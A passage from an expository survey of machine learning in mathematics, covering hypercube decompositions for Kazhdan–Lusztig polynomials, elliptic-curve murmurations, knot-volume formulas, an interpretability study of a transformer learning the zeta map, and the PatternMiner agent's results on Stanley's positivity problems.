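3. For each node in J, consider the edges that lead up from it to nodes outside J. Take any set of these edges in which no upper end lies below another. The set must be the bottom edges of exactly one hypercube in the graph.

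The condition about diamonds came from earlier work by Leonardo Patimo, so the definition combines the clue from the network with existing ideas in the field.

### A worked example of the formula

The formula uses a modified polynomial, which Blundell and colleagues call the q-derivative of P. For an interval of length d it is

P̂(q) = (P(q) − qᵈ P(1/q)) / (1 − q)

The formula expresses it as a sum:

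P̂ = inductive piece + hypercube piece

Both pieces depend only on polynomials for smaller intervals inside the original one. The usual method has no such restriction.

Blundell and colleagues use the ten-permutation interval as their first example. Every smaller interval that ends at 3412 has polynomial 1.

The hypercube piece is computed from the two edges that lead out of J from 1324. Each edge contributes the polynomial of the interval from its upper end to 3412, which is 1. The square that the edges form contributes q − 1 times the polynomial of the interval from its top corner, 3214, to 3412, which is also 1. The total is 1 + 1 + (q − 1) = 1 + q. Replacing q by 1/q and multiplying by q² turns this into q + q². In larger intervals, every non-empty set of hypercube edges contributes a term multiplied by a power of q − 1.

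The inductive piece combines q-derivatives of intervals inside J. This example uses only one, for the interval from 1324 to 1432. That interval has length 2 and polynomial 1, so its q-derivative is (1 − q²)/(1 − q) = 1 + q.

Adding the pieces gives P̂ = 1 + 2q + q², and multiplying by 1 − q gives 1 + q − q² − q³. The degree of P is at most (d − 1)/2, which is 1 here, so P consists of the first two terms of this product, 1 + q.

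### The theorem and the BBDVW conjecture

Blundell and colleagues proved a new theorem about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. For permutations of any size, cutting an interval by the position of its smallest number always gives a hypercube decomposition, and the formula is correct for that decomposition.

The theorem does not prove combinatorial invariance, because finding this particular cut requires the labels. Someone who has only the unlabelled graph can list all its hypercube decompositions. One of them must be the cut by the smallest number, but there is no obvious way to tell which.

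The researchers then tried the formula on the other decompositions, and it kept giving the right answer. They conjectured that it always does. This is called the BBDVW conjecture, after their initials. If it is true, any of the decompositions will do, so there is no need to know which one comes from the labels. Combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups would follow, along with an explicit method for computing the polynomial from the shape.

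The proof of the theorem shows why the general conjecture is harder. It treats the coefficients of P̂ as counts of the features of a geometric space in each dimension. For the ten-permutation interval, the space is the product of two spheres, and the polynomial 1 + 2q + q² counts a point, two independent families of spheres, and the whole space. The proof removes one sphere from the space. That sphere accounts for the hypercube piece, q + q². The rest can shrink onto an opposite sphere, which accounts for the inductive piece, 1 + q.

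When a space is cut in two, the counts for the parts do not always add up to the count for the whole, because some features can cancel. Blundell and colleagues ruled out cancellation for their cut using purity, a property of certain well-behaved spaces. They had no proof of the corresponding fact for an arbitrary hypercube decomposition, but they showed that the conjecture would follow if a certain group associated with the decomposition were pure.

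As in the knot work, the proof does not depend on the network. The network sometimes predicted the wrong coefficient, so it was not computing the exact formula.

### What the computer checks showed

The 2021 paper reported that the BBDVW conjecture had passed tests on all of the roughly three million intervals in the groups up to S₇, and on more than 130,000 intervals of different shapes from S₈ and S₉. By their 2022 paper, Blundell and colleagues had raised the number from S₈ and S₉ to over a million. They tested every hypercube decomposition of each interval.

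The false knot conjecture had also passed millions of tests, but there are two reasons to trust these tests more. The BBDVW conjecture is an exact equation between polynomials, so a single wrong coefficient in any interval would refute it, and the tests covered every case up to S₇.

Still, the conjecture covers permutations of every size, and seven is small. A million intervals is also a tiny fraction of those in S₉. If the formula fails only when many hypercubes interact in a way that requires permutations of, say, fifteen numbers, none of these tests would have caught it.

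Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials exist for all Coxeter groups, a large family of groups generated by reflections that includes the symmetric groups. One Coxeter group, the symmetry group of the icosahedron, contains an interval with no hypercube decomposition. So even a proof of the BBDVW conjecture would not establish combinatorial invariance for every Coxeter group.

### Partial results from 2022 to 2026

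Other mathematicians took up hypercube decompositions within a few years. Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved the BBDVW conjecture for lower intervals, the first non-trivial class to be settled. Combinatorial invariance was already known for lower intervals, but the earlier proof did not show that every hypercube decomposition gives the correct polynomial. Barkley and Gaetz also worked out how the conjecture relates to several similar formulas proposed by others.

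In a 2025 paper, the same two mathematicians proved a new case of the combinatorial invariance conjecture, for a wider class called elementary intervals. Their proof used hypercube decompositions, a concept nobody had defined before the machine-learning project.

Another approach is to prove invariance for one coefficient at a time. In *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026) proved it for the coefficient of q in all Coxeter groups. For intervals of length up to 4, that settles the whole polynomial, because the constant term is 1 and there are no higher powers. At lengths 5 and 6 the polynomial can also have a q² term, and they proved full invariance for these lengths too. Invariance remained unproved for much longer intervals, although Zeng and colleagues narrowed down the form a counterexample of length 13 could take.

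Some specialists worked with other structures, including special matchings. A special matching pairs each permutation in an interval with one directly above or below it, in a way that respects the order. When one exists, it gives a method for computing the polynomial from smaller intervals. But many intervals have none, including the ten-permutation example. A special matching there would have to pair 1324 with one of the four permutations in the next row, say 1342. The other three in that row would then need partners above 1342, but only two permutations are available.

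Caselli and Marietti (2026), in *A Simple Classification of the Special Matchings in the Symmetric Group*, partly get around this. They extend an interval downward to a larger one that does have a special matching, and reconstruct the larger interval from the shape of the smaller one. Their method computes the polynomial from the shape alone whenever the bottom permutation has at most one inversion, so it covers the ten-permutation example, whose bottom permutation, 1324, has one inversion.

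### The proof of the invariance conjecture

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical papers that an internal model had produced. One of them proved the combinatorial invariance conjecture. The average result in the collection used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Not every paper in the collection has a computer-checked proof. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians who cite the invariance proof have so far written little about how it works or who has checked it. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for Flipclasses with Small Residues*, mention neither a Lean version of the proof nor its method, so it is unclear whether the proof used hypercube decompositions.

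Caselli and Marietti had completed a preliminary version of their paper when the OpenAI proof appeared, and they published it because they consider their approach interesting in its own right. Esposito and colleagues are working on a stronger conjecture about paths through an interval. If a path goes from u to v in two steps, its middle permutation can be exchanged for another in a natural way, and they call this exchange a flip. Repeated flips sort the longer paths into classes. They conjecture that the structure of a class determines a certain count of the paths in it, which would imply combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups. They proved this for the classes in which the count is 1, but the general case is open even after the OpenAI proof.

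Similarly, the BBDVW conjecture implies combinatorial invariance, but proving combinatorial invariance would not prove the conjecture. It would show that the shape determines the polynomial, but not that the conjectured formula produces that polynomial from every hypercube decomposition.

The OpenAI result leaves fewer cases of the conjecture to prove. Suppose two intervals have the same shape, and a hypercube decomposition of the first matches the cut by the smallest number in the second. The theorem of Blundell and colleagues shows that the formula is correct for the second interval. Since the two intervals and all their matching parts have the same polynomials, the formula is also correct for the first. The remaining cases are decompositions that do not match such a cut in any interval of the same shape. Nobody appears to have published a proof or counterexample for these cases.

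Five years after the network suggested the general pattern, it still has no complete proof, although the question that motivated it has been answered. Mathematicians have used the pattern anyway. Barkley and Gaetz could prove theorems with hypercube decompositions because the definition is exact, even though they did not know whether the formula works for all of them.

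## Two statistical patterns: elliptic-curve murmurations and knot volume

The knot inequality and the hypercube formula are claims about every case. Many learned patterns are looser, and either hold on average over a large collection or give each answer to within a few percent. Number theorists have proved several theorems about one such pattern, an oscillation in averages called murmurations. Another is a short formula that estimates a knot's volume from its Jones polynomial. It works well on tables of knots, but the people who found it could not explain why.

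### Elliptic curves and their rank

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation in two variables, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists look for its rational solutions, in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. He, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare two curves in *Murmurations*. The curve y² + y = x³ + x² + x has only two rational solutions, (0, 0) and (0, −1), while y² + y = x³ − x has infinitely many, including (6, 14) and (1/4, −5/8).

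The rank of a curve measures how large its set of rational solutions is. The rank is 0 if the curve has finitely many solutions and 1 or more if it has infinitely many. The two curves above have ranks 0 and 1. When He and colleagues wrote in March 2026, nobody had an algorithm that provably finds the rank of every elliptic curve.

Solutions are easier to count modulo a prime p, where the two sides of the equation need only leave the same remainder when divided by p. There are p² pairs of remainders to try, and on average about p of them work. The number a_p is p minus the actual count. For example, y² + y = x³ − x has 16 solutions modulo 11, so a₁₁ = 11 − 16 = −5. Helmut Hasse proved that a_p always lies between −2√p and 2√p.

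| Curve | a₂ | a₃ | a₅ | a₇ | a₁₁ | a₁₃ | Sum for all primes below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y² + y = x³ + x² + x (rank 0) | 0 | −2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −4 | 31 |
| y² + y = x³ − x (rank 1) | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −5 | −2 | −14 |

The rank 1 curve has more solutions than expected modulo most of these primes. This fits an old rule of thumb that curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo primes, and so more negative values of a_p. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which came out of computer experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, makes this idea precise.

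The conductor N of an elliptic curve is a whole number that measures how complicated the curve is. Its prime factors are the primes modulo which the curve develops a sharp point or crosses itself. The root number ε is either 1 or −1 and comes from a symmetry of a function built from all the a_p. It is 1 for curves of rank 0 and −1 for curves of rank 1. Mathematicians conjecture that it is 1 whenever the rank is even and −1 whenever the rank is odd.

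### From a classifier to an average

The project began with an online talk by Yang-Hui He in August 2020, according to Quanta Magazine (2024). Yang-Hui He had been feeding mathematical data into neural networks for several years but was pessimistic about using them in number theory. Thomas Oliver was in the audience, and he and Kyu-Hwan Lee began working with He, mainly to learn what machine learning was.

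They described each curve by its list of a_p values and trained a logistic regression to predict the rank. For one set of tests, they drew 20,000 curves of each rank with conductors up to 100,000. The model separated rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 0.961, and rank 1 from rank 2 with a precision of 0.999.

The success meant that the lists for different ranks were distributed differently. An obvious way to compare the distributions is by their centres, which here are the averages of a_p at each prime. In 2022 the three of them and Alexey Pozdnyakov plotted these averages against p and saw waves. The plots resembled a flock of starlings, hence the name "murmurations".

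The wave also appeared in an analysis that used no information about rank. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data varies most. The team applied it to curves described by their values of a_p at the 564 primes below 4,096. The leading direction roughly separated the ranks, and its 564 components, plotted in order, traced the same kind of wave.

The more elaborate tools were less useful. He and colleagues report that saliency curves and convolutional filters detect murmurations, but that the signal comes mostly from Mestre–Nagao sums, weighted sums of the a_p that number theorists already used to estimate rank. Attribution methods thus mainly recovered a known quantity. The new pattern appeared in an average that anyone could have computed, and experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have found murmurations in their own data.

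### The averaging recipe

The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a range of conductors, and either even or odd rank.
2. Collect the curves that qualify, counting curves with identical a_p at every prime as one.
3. For each prime p, average a_p over the collection.
4. Plot the averages against p.

He and colleagues give the results for conductors between 200 and 400, where there are 256 classes of curves with even rank and 190 with odd rank. These are some of the averages:

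| Prime | 2 | 13 | 29 | 53 | 67 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even rank | 0.137 | 0.770 | 0.039 | −1.484 | −1.648 | 0.703 |
| Odd rank | −0.242 | −2.263 | −0.974 | 1.505 | 0.316 | −1.789 |

The odd-rank averages rise above zero around p = 50 and then fall again, although by the old rule of thumb they should be negative throughout. The even-rank averages do roughly the opposite.

The position of the wave depends on the size of p relative to the conductor. The team made separate plots for conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 20,000 and 20,000 to 40,000, and stretched them to the same width. The peaks and crossings lined up, although no elliptic curve appears in more than one plot.

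The effect is small compared with the variation between curves. At p = 53, a_p can be anything from −14 to 14, and the averages for even and odd rank differ by only about 3. A single value of a_p is therefore almost no help in guessing a curve's rank, but a classifier can combine hundreds of them.

### Zubrilina's theorem for modular forms

The first proof concerned modular forms, which are unusually symmetric functions. The basic ones, called newforms, each have a level N, a weight k, a root number and a sequence of coefficients a_p. By the modularity theorem, every elliptic curve has a matching newform of weight 2, with the same a_p and a level equal to the curve's conductor. Most newforms of weight 2 don't match an elliptic curve. Near level 10,000, each level typically has several hundred of them, of which about four do.

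Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, proved that the pattern exists when one averages over all the newforms. Her theorem covers any fixed even weight and levels that are squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides them. For weight 2, let a prime P and the levels grow together so that P/N stays close to a fixed number y. Then the average of ε·a_P approaches

M(y) = β√y − γy + α × (sum of ν(r)√(4y − r²) over whole numbers r from 1 to 2√y)

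Here α, β and γ are constants, and ν(r) is a factor that depends on the primes dividing r. The theorem gives formulas for all of them.

The proof relies on a trace formula, an exact expression for the sum of ε·a_P over all the newforms at one level. For weight 2, a squarefree level N above 1 and a prime P that does not divide N, the sum equals

½H(4PN) + (sum of H(4PN − r²N²) over r from 1 to 2√(P/N)) − (P + 1)

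The class number H(D) counts quadratic expressions of a certain type. Level 11 is a good test because it has only one newform, which matches the curve y² + y = x³ − x² and has root number 1. For P = 3, the formula gives ½H(132) + H(11) − 4 = 2 + 1 − 4 = −1. A direct count gives 4 solutions to the curve's equation modulo 3, so a₃ = 3 − 4 = −1.

Dividing by the number of newforms, which is roughly proportional to N, gives the average. Individual class numbers are erratic, but the average of H(D) over many levels is close to a constant times √D. So the first term becomes a multiple of √(PN)/N, which is √y, the middle terms become multiples of √(4y − r²), and P + 1 becomes a multiple of y. These are the three parts of M(y).

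The shape of the wave follows from the formula. When y is below 1/4, there are no values of r to sum over, so M(y) is about 7.9√y − 17y. It rises to about 0.9 near y = 0.05, then falls through zero near y = 0.21. New terms enter at y = 1/4, 1, 9/4 and so on, and each pushes the curve up again.

Zubrilina's (2025) proof, published in the leading journal *Inventiones mathematicae*, needed repairs. The following year, Nelson, Ross and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *On murmurations* that the paper misstated the trace formula. It placed a factor that depends on r outside the sum instead of inside, then estimated the sum without that factor. The factor is 1 for weight 2, so this particular error doesn't affect the case closest to elliptic curves. Nelson and colleagues supplied a corrected proof for all even weights, following Zubrilina's strategy, and the theorem stands as she stated it.

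They also replaced her proof of a result about large y with one that does not assume the Riemann hypothesis. Her proof relied on that assumption and had a gap even with it.

Other theorems cover different families of modular forms. *Murmurations of modular forms in the weight aspect* (Bober, Booker and colleagues, 2023) keeps the level at 1 and lets the weight grow. It assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers many more functions than the Riemann hypothesis that AI helped prove in November 2026. *Murmurations in the depth aspect* (2026) treats levels that are odd powers of a single prime. Its main theorem needs no unproved assumption, though the generalized hypothesis would give a smaller error term. *Joint level-weight murmurations for holomorphic newforms* (Cardi, 2026) lets the level and weight vary together, also without unproved assumptions.

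### What is proved for elliptic curves

None of these theorems proves the original observation. An average over several hundred newforms at each level gives little information about the four or so that correspond to elliptic curves, and no trace formula isolates those.

Ordering elliptic curves by conductor is another obstacle. Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, note that almost no statistical results exist for curves ordered this way, and they call the prospects for even a partial proof "grim". Much more is known when curves are ordered by height, which measures the size of the coefficients. For y² = x³ + Ax + B, the height is the larger of 4|A|³ and 27B².

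But the murmurations disappear if one orders the curves by height and averages a_p at a fixed prime, probably because curves of similar height can have very different conductors, so the average mixes values from different parts of the wave. Jonathan Bober suggested first adding up ε·a_p for each curve over the primes for which p/N lies in a chosen interval, such as 0.20 to 0.21, and only then averaging over the curves. This lines up the waves from different curves, and the murmurations reappear.

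Sawin and Sutherland conjectured an exact formula for these averages, an infinite sum of Bessel functions (standard oscillating functions). They tested it on elliptic curves of height up to 2²⁸, and the fit improved as they included more curves, though the data still lay slightly below the prediction. They considered whether rank 2 curves might be responsible, but the share of such curves rises over the tested range while the discrepancy shrinks.

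They also proved a closely related theorem with no unproved assumptions. It differs from the conjecture in two ways:

- The interval has soft edges, so that terms near its ends count for less.
- The sum runs over whole numbers with no prime factor up to some bound P, and P goes to infinity only after the number of curves has. With P = 5, for instance, the sum includes 7, 11 and 13 but also 49.

Sawin and Sutherland think the soft edges could be removed with more work, but restricting the sum to primes seems very difficult. For any fixed P, infinitely many composite numbers are still allowed. To exclude them all, P would have to grow with the conductors, which the theorem doesn't allow.

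Alex Cowan's result in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) deals with primes, for curves ordered by height. It assumes the ratios conjectures, which predict averages of certain functions in number theory. It also assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis for several families, along with some further conjectures. Sawin and Sutherland add that nobody knew how to compute the wave from Cowan's formula, so the formula could not be compared with data.

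As of November 2026, nobody had proved a formula for the murmurations of elliptic curves, according to Kumar's *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026). Kumar sharpened a simpler result of Sawin and Sutherland, in which the sum runs over all whole numbers. For heights up to X, the formula remains correct even if the interval shrinks almost as fast as X^(−3/10). This allows a much closer look at individual parts of the wave, but the sum still isn't restricted to primes.

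In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) describes murmurations as, to his knowledge, the first conjecture raised with the help of AI that remains open and that serious number theorists are working on. If work by other mathematicians counts too, the BBDVW conjecture of 2021 seems to be an earlier example.

### Predicting the volume of a knot

The Jones polynomial is a knot invariant that one can compute from the crossings in a diagram of the knot. For the figure-eight knot it is q² − q + 1 − q⁻¹ + q⁻². The polynomial's definition does not use the geometry that gives a knot its hyperbolic volume.

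People suspected a connection well before anyone tried machine learning. The volume conjecture relates the volume to the limit of an infinite sequence of more complicated polynomials, of which the Jones polynomial is the simplest. In a note from 2000, Nathan Dunfield pointed out that the ordinary Jones polynomial already carries some of the information. He substituted q = −1, which gives 5 for the figure-eight knot, and found that for alternating knots the logarithm of the result, ignoring its sign, roughly tracks the volume. (In an alternating knot, the strand passes over and under by turns.)

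Vishnu Jejjala, Arjun Kar and Onkar Parrikar trained a network on the whole polynomial in *Deep Learning the Hyperbolic Volume of a Knot* (2019). Their data covered all 313,209 hyperbolic knots with up to 15 crossings, but they used only 10% for training. The network's predictions were off by about 2.5% on average. *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning* (2022) used similar methods to look for links between other knot invariants. It adds that the largest eigenvalues of the weight matrices varied little between training runs, which suggests that the network learned a stable relationship each time.

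In 2020 Jessica Craven, Jejjala and Kar extracted a short formula, which they published in *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula* (2020). It has the form

volume ≈ a × log(|J(ω)| + b) + c

where J(ω) is the value of the Jones polynomial at a fixed complex number ω, one of whose powers is 1, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. The formula is a close relative of Dunfield's observation. It too takes the logarithm of one value of the polynomial, but at a different point and with an adjustment.

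### What a theorem about volume could claim

No formula can compute a knot's volume exactly from its Jones polynomial, because some knots have the same polynomial but different volumes. These volumes typically differ by about 3%. For example, if two such knots have volumes 20 and 20.6, any formula that uses only the polynomial must give the same answer for both. The best single answer, about 20.3, is off by about 1.5% for each knot.

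*Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula* calls the network's accuracy essentially optimal because of these pairs. That looks a little generous, since a 3% gap forces an error of only about 1.5%, and a knot with a unique polynomial forces none.

A theorem could instead limit the error by stating that the formula is within some fixed percentage of the true volume for every hyperbolic knot. The pairs show that this percentage would have to be at least 1.5, and a pair with a wider gap would raise that minimum. If someone found pairs of knots with the same Jones polynomial whose volumes differed by larger and larger factors, no useful bound of this kind could hold for any formula based on that polynomial. A table of small knots cannot rule this out, just as checking millions of ordinary knots did not reveal that the conjecture about the signature was false.

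Mathematicians have proved looser bounds, such as the "volumish" theorem, which limits the volume of an alternating knot from above and below using two coefficients of the Jones polynomial. *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning* reports that the 2019 network predicted volumes more accurately than models based on such bounds, at least for the knots in the tables.

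In 2020 Craven and colleagues had no analytic explanation of why the volume could be predicted this well. It is unclear whether anyone has since proved a bound on the error of their formula.

### Turning a statistical pattern into an exact statement

A theorem about volume could also be about the average error, which would allow for some knots with large errors. "The error is about 3%" can't yet be proved as a theorem, because it describes a particular table. A precise conjecture might be that, as n grows, the average percentage error over all hyperbolic knots with at most n crossings approaches a limit of at most 3. This could well be false, since the constants a, b and c came from knots with few crossings and may not suit knots with a thousand.

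The murmuration plots went through the same process. "The averages oscillate" became a theorem only after mathematicians had chosen which objects to average, how to order and weight them, which ratio to hold constant as everything grows, and which function the averages should approach. These choices affect whether there is a pattern at all, as the ordering by height shows. With so many options, a wave in a finite table could be an accident of how someone averaged it. A theorem about the limit rules this out for the averaging method it covers.

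A proof requires an exact statement, but having one is not enough. Sawin and Sutherland's conjecture is explicit and agrees well with the data, but it remains unproved because nobody can control the sum over primes. Zubrilina could prove her theorem because the trace formula gives the total for each level, so she did not have to examine the newforms one by one. There appears to be no comparable formula for summing volumes or Jones polynomials over all knots with n crossings, so even a well-chosen statement about the average error might be too hard to prove for now.

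A proof about averages also doesn't show how well one can predict individual cases. Hua and Mok (2026), in *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation*, extended Zubrilina's theorem for weight 2 from primes to prime powers. They proved that the averages for squares, cubes and every other fixed power follow the same wave as the averages for primes, once each is plotted at the right position. They then trained classifiers on elliptic curves, using the coefficients for a single power at a time, from squares up to twelfth powers. Most did little better than chance at predicting the rank or the root number. Adding the coefficients for squares and cubes to those for primes improved predictions of the root number by only about 0.74 percentage points, and it worsened predictions when the model had to choose among three ranks.

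## Theorems read out of a network's internal computation

In the knot and permutation projects, attribution scores showed which inputs a network relied on, and the mathematicians worked out a statement without knowing how the network used them. In a few later projects, researchers derived the mathematics from the network's intermediate calculations. In the clearest case, studying a small network trained on Dyck paths led three mathematicians to an algorithm that they then proved correct.

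### Dyck paths and the zeta map

A Dyck path of semilength n crosses an n-by-n grid from the bottom left corner to the top right, moving up or right at each step and never dropping below the diagonal. Writing 1 for up and 0 for right turns the path into a string. Reading each 1 as an opening bracket and each 0 as a closing one gives balanced brackets, so 11010010 is (()())(). There are five Dyck paths of semilength 3 and 742,900 of semilength 13.

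The level of a position is the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Level | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Mathematicians attach several numbers to a Dyck path:

- The area is the number of whole grid squares between the path and the diagonal. In this example the rows contain 0, 1, 1 and 0 squares, from bottom to top, so the area is 2.
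- The dinv is the number of pairs of rows with equal counts, plus the number of pairs in which the lower row has exactly one square more than the upper. Here it is 2 + 2 = 4.
- The bounce comes from a second path, which goes up until it meets the start of a right step, then right to the diagonal, and repeats. Each return to the diagonal before the end adds the number of rows still above it.

The q,t-Catalan numbers are polynomials that arise in algebra. One formula for them sums over Dyck paths using their area and bounce, and another uses dinv and area. The formulas agree because James Haglund's zeta map, a bijection on Dyck paths, turns dinv into area and area into bounce.

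The usual method scans the row counts several times, starting with pass k = 0. Pass k writes a 0 for every row with k − 1 squares and a 1 for every row with k squares. For the counts 0, 1, 1, 0, the passes give 11, 0110 and 00, so the image is 11011000, which has area 4 and bounce 2.

### The network and its attention weights

In *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025), Xiaoyu Huang, Blake Jackson and Kyu-Hwan Lee, one of the discoverers of murmurations, trained a transformer to compute the image of a path under this map. Transformers are the type of network behind chatbots. This one has an encoder, which converts each input position into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the output one symbol at a time. Before writing each symbol, the decoder gives every input position an attention weight, which sets how much that position contributes.

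Large transformers learned the map with about 99% accuracy for semilengths from 11 to 16. The team then shrank the network to one encoder layer and one decoder layer, each with a single set of attention weights, hoping to make it easier to read. The smaller network had 339,716 parameters and still reached 100% accuracy on paths of semilength 13.

The decoder's attention weights showed three patterns:

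- For the first output symbol, the weight fell mostly on the positions with the highest level.
- Up steps got almost no weight at any point.
- As the output grew, the weight often moved along consecutive right steps, each one level lower than the last.

To check these impressions, the team blocked all attention to up steps, which lowered accuracy by only 1.5%. They also trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers, to recover the level. The probe did so with 84% accuracy, as Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) report in the fuller account, *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

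### The algorithm and its proof

These clues suggested an algorithm that the team named the scaffolding map. A peak is a 1 followed immediately by a 0. The algorithm starts at the highest peak and moves markers outward from the peaks:

1. List all markers and all peaks at the current level, from right to left, and write down the step at each position.
2. Move every marker on a 0 one place right and every marker on a 1 one place left. Remove it if it lands on the other symbol or runs off the end.
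3. Put a new marker to the right of each peak just listed, and another to its left if the step there is a 1.
4. Go down one level and repeat until the output is as long as the input.

The path 11010010 has peaks at positions 2 and 4, on level 2, and at position 7, on level 1.

| Level | Positions listed | Symbols written |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | 11 |
| 1 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 1001 |
| 0 | 8, 6 | 00 |

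After the first row, new markers go to positions 5, 3 and 1, and the peak at 7 joins them on level 1. The marker at 5 then moves to 6, the markers at 3 and 1 disappear, and the peak at 7 places a marker at 8.

The output is 11100100. This is 11011000 read backwards with 0s and 1s swapped, because the software that generated the training data uses a mirrored version of the zeta map.

The level falls by one with every move away from a peak, in either direction. So at each level, the algorithm lists exactly the positions with that level.

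The 2025 paper stated that the algorithm always gives the mirrored zeta map, and the 2026 paper proved it for paths of every semilength. The proof matches each up step to its own row and each right step to the row of its matching opening bracket. This row has k − 1 squares for an up step that reaches level k and k squares for a right step that ends at level k. Block k of the output therefore has a 1 for every row with k − 1 squares and a 0 for every row with k squares, as the mirrored recipe requires. The order is also correct, because no other position at level k lies between a right step and its matching bracket.

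The theorem gives a new description of a map that mathematicians already understood. Huang and colleagues say their algorithm is reminiscent of older "sweep" algorithms for the zeta map, which also read steps level by level. They chose a known map to test whether it was possible to extract an algorithm from a network.

### Does the network run this algorithm?

The theorem does not mention the network, so the claim that the network runs the scaffolding map rests on the attention patterns and the two experiments. This evidence fits the map only loosely. The algorithm needs exact levels, but the probe often got them wrong even when the network's outputs were correct. The network may store levels in a form that a linear probe can't fully recover, or it may do something else. Many of the markers also travel along up steps, which the decoder barely attends to, so the researchers apparently supplied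 that part of the algorithm. Huang and colleagues say that the network appears to implement a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm, and that even small models can reach different internal solutions from different random starting points.

Attention patterns can mislead, even when a transformer is trained on a simple task. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict the next bracket in strings with several types of bracket. They proved that one layer's attention can be nearly random without harming the predictions. Most of the accurate networks they trained also did not focus their attention on the last unclosed bracket, a pattern that earlier researchers had seen and that looked like an obvious method for the task.

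A network's computation may not have a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that several different algorithms could pass the standard causal tests for the same network.

### PatternMiner's research cycle

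Huang and colleagues studied one network by hand. Zeng and colleagues built PatternMiner, in which a language-model agent carries out every step from data to proof. The user supplies a budget and a broad goal, such as finding when a certain family of numbers is zero.

The agent compares each small model with a trivial baseline, such as always giving the most common answer, and scores the model separately on random examples and past counterexamples. When it proposes a property that a neural network might use, it checks whether the property could be detected equally well in an untrained network. It can also use activation patching, which copies internal values from one example into the calculation for another to see whether the answer changes. Any counterexamples to its conjectures go back into the training data.

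The agent can attempt a proof at any time, and a separate review then tries to find errors in it.

Much of the search concerns hard negatives, which are examples that meet every known condition for having a property and still lack it.

### Results on Stanley's problems

The five test problems come from Richard Stanley's 2000 survey of positivity problems, which involve explaining why certain numbers are never negative or finding what they count. PatternMiner worked on them over 205 research sessions.

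| Problem | New theorem | Known result recovered | Idea refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker coefficients | None | Two sets of inequalities | A condition on the first two parts |
| Schubert structure constants | Limits of projection tests; a positivity inequality | Two conditions that force a zero | None listed |
| Row sums of character tables | A formula and a fast algorithm for some partitions | Formulas for hook-shaped partitions | A learned pairing rule |
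| Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | Limits on how invariance could fail at length 13 | Invariance up to length 12 | Two single-threshold rules |
| Monomial immanants | Positivity for a new family | None | A shortcut for the proof |

Schubert structure constants count geometric arrangements. For example, an arrangement might consist of a point p and a line L through it in the plane. If p must lie on two given lines and L must pass through a given point, exactly one arrangement works. If p must lie on three lines in general position, none does. A projection test keeps only part of such a problem, perhaps just the conditions on p. The agent needed human redirection to reach the theorem that no fixed number of retained parts always suffices. The new positivity inequality also settled two conjectures that other mathematicians had published earlier in 2026.

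The partitions 1 + 1 + 1, 2 + 1 and 2 + 1 of 3 give a small counterexample to the two-part Kronecker condition. Subtracting the first two parts of each from 3 leaves 1, 0 and 0. The first number is larger than the sum of the other two, so under the condition the coefficient should be zero, but it is 1.

The row-sum idea failed on held-out data. To show that a difference between two counts is never negative, one can pair every object in the second group with a different object in the first. A linear model learned such a pairing for all 22 training objects, but it produced five clashes on 17 held-out objects. Rules with random weights produced a median of four.

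For immanants, a computer checked 776,891 coefficients and found none negative, but an algebraic argument proves the theorem for infinitely many cases. OpenAI's model proved the full invariance conjecture, which made the restrictions at length 13 obsolete.

Some of the agent's mistakes had little to do with interpretation. The agent misapplied a published theorem because it missed conditions stated elsewhere in the paper. It also trained a classifier whose answer depended on the order of two permutations, although the number to be predicted is the same in either order.

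### How much did interpretation contribute?

Reading networks contributed little to PatternMiner's new theorems. Zeng and colleagues report that the immanant theorem came from computation and symbolic reasoning, and that the small classifier for that problem addressed a different question. The Kazhdan–Lusztig results came from computations and algebra after the learned rules had failed. The projection theorem came from the search for hard negatives and the human hint.

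Interpretation led the agent to several known results, including the Kronecker inequalities and both Schubert conditions. But the researchers later recovered the Schubert conditions without model predictions, by searching the recorded Schubert data using 37 hand-picked features. This test favored the search without predictions, because people had developed the features during the earlier work.

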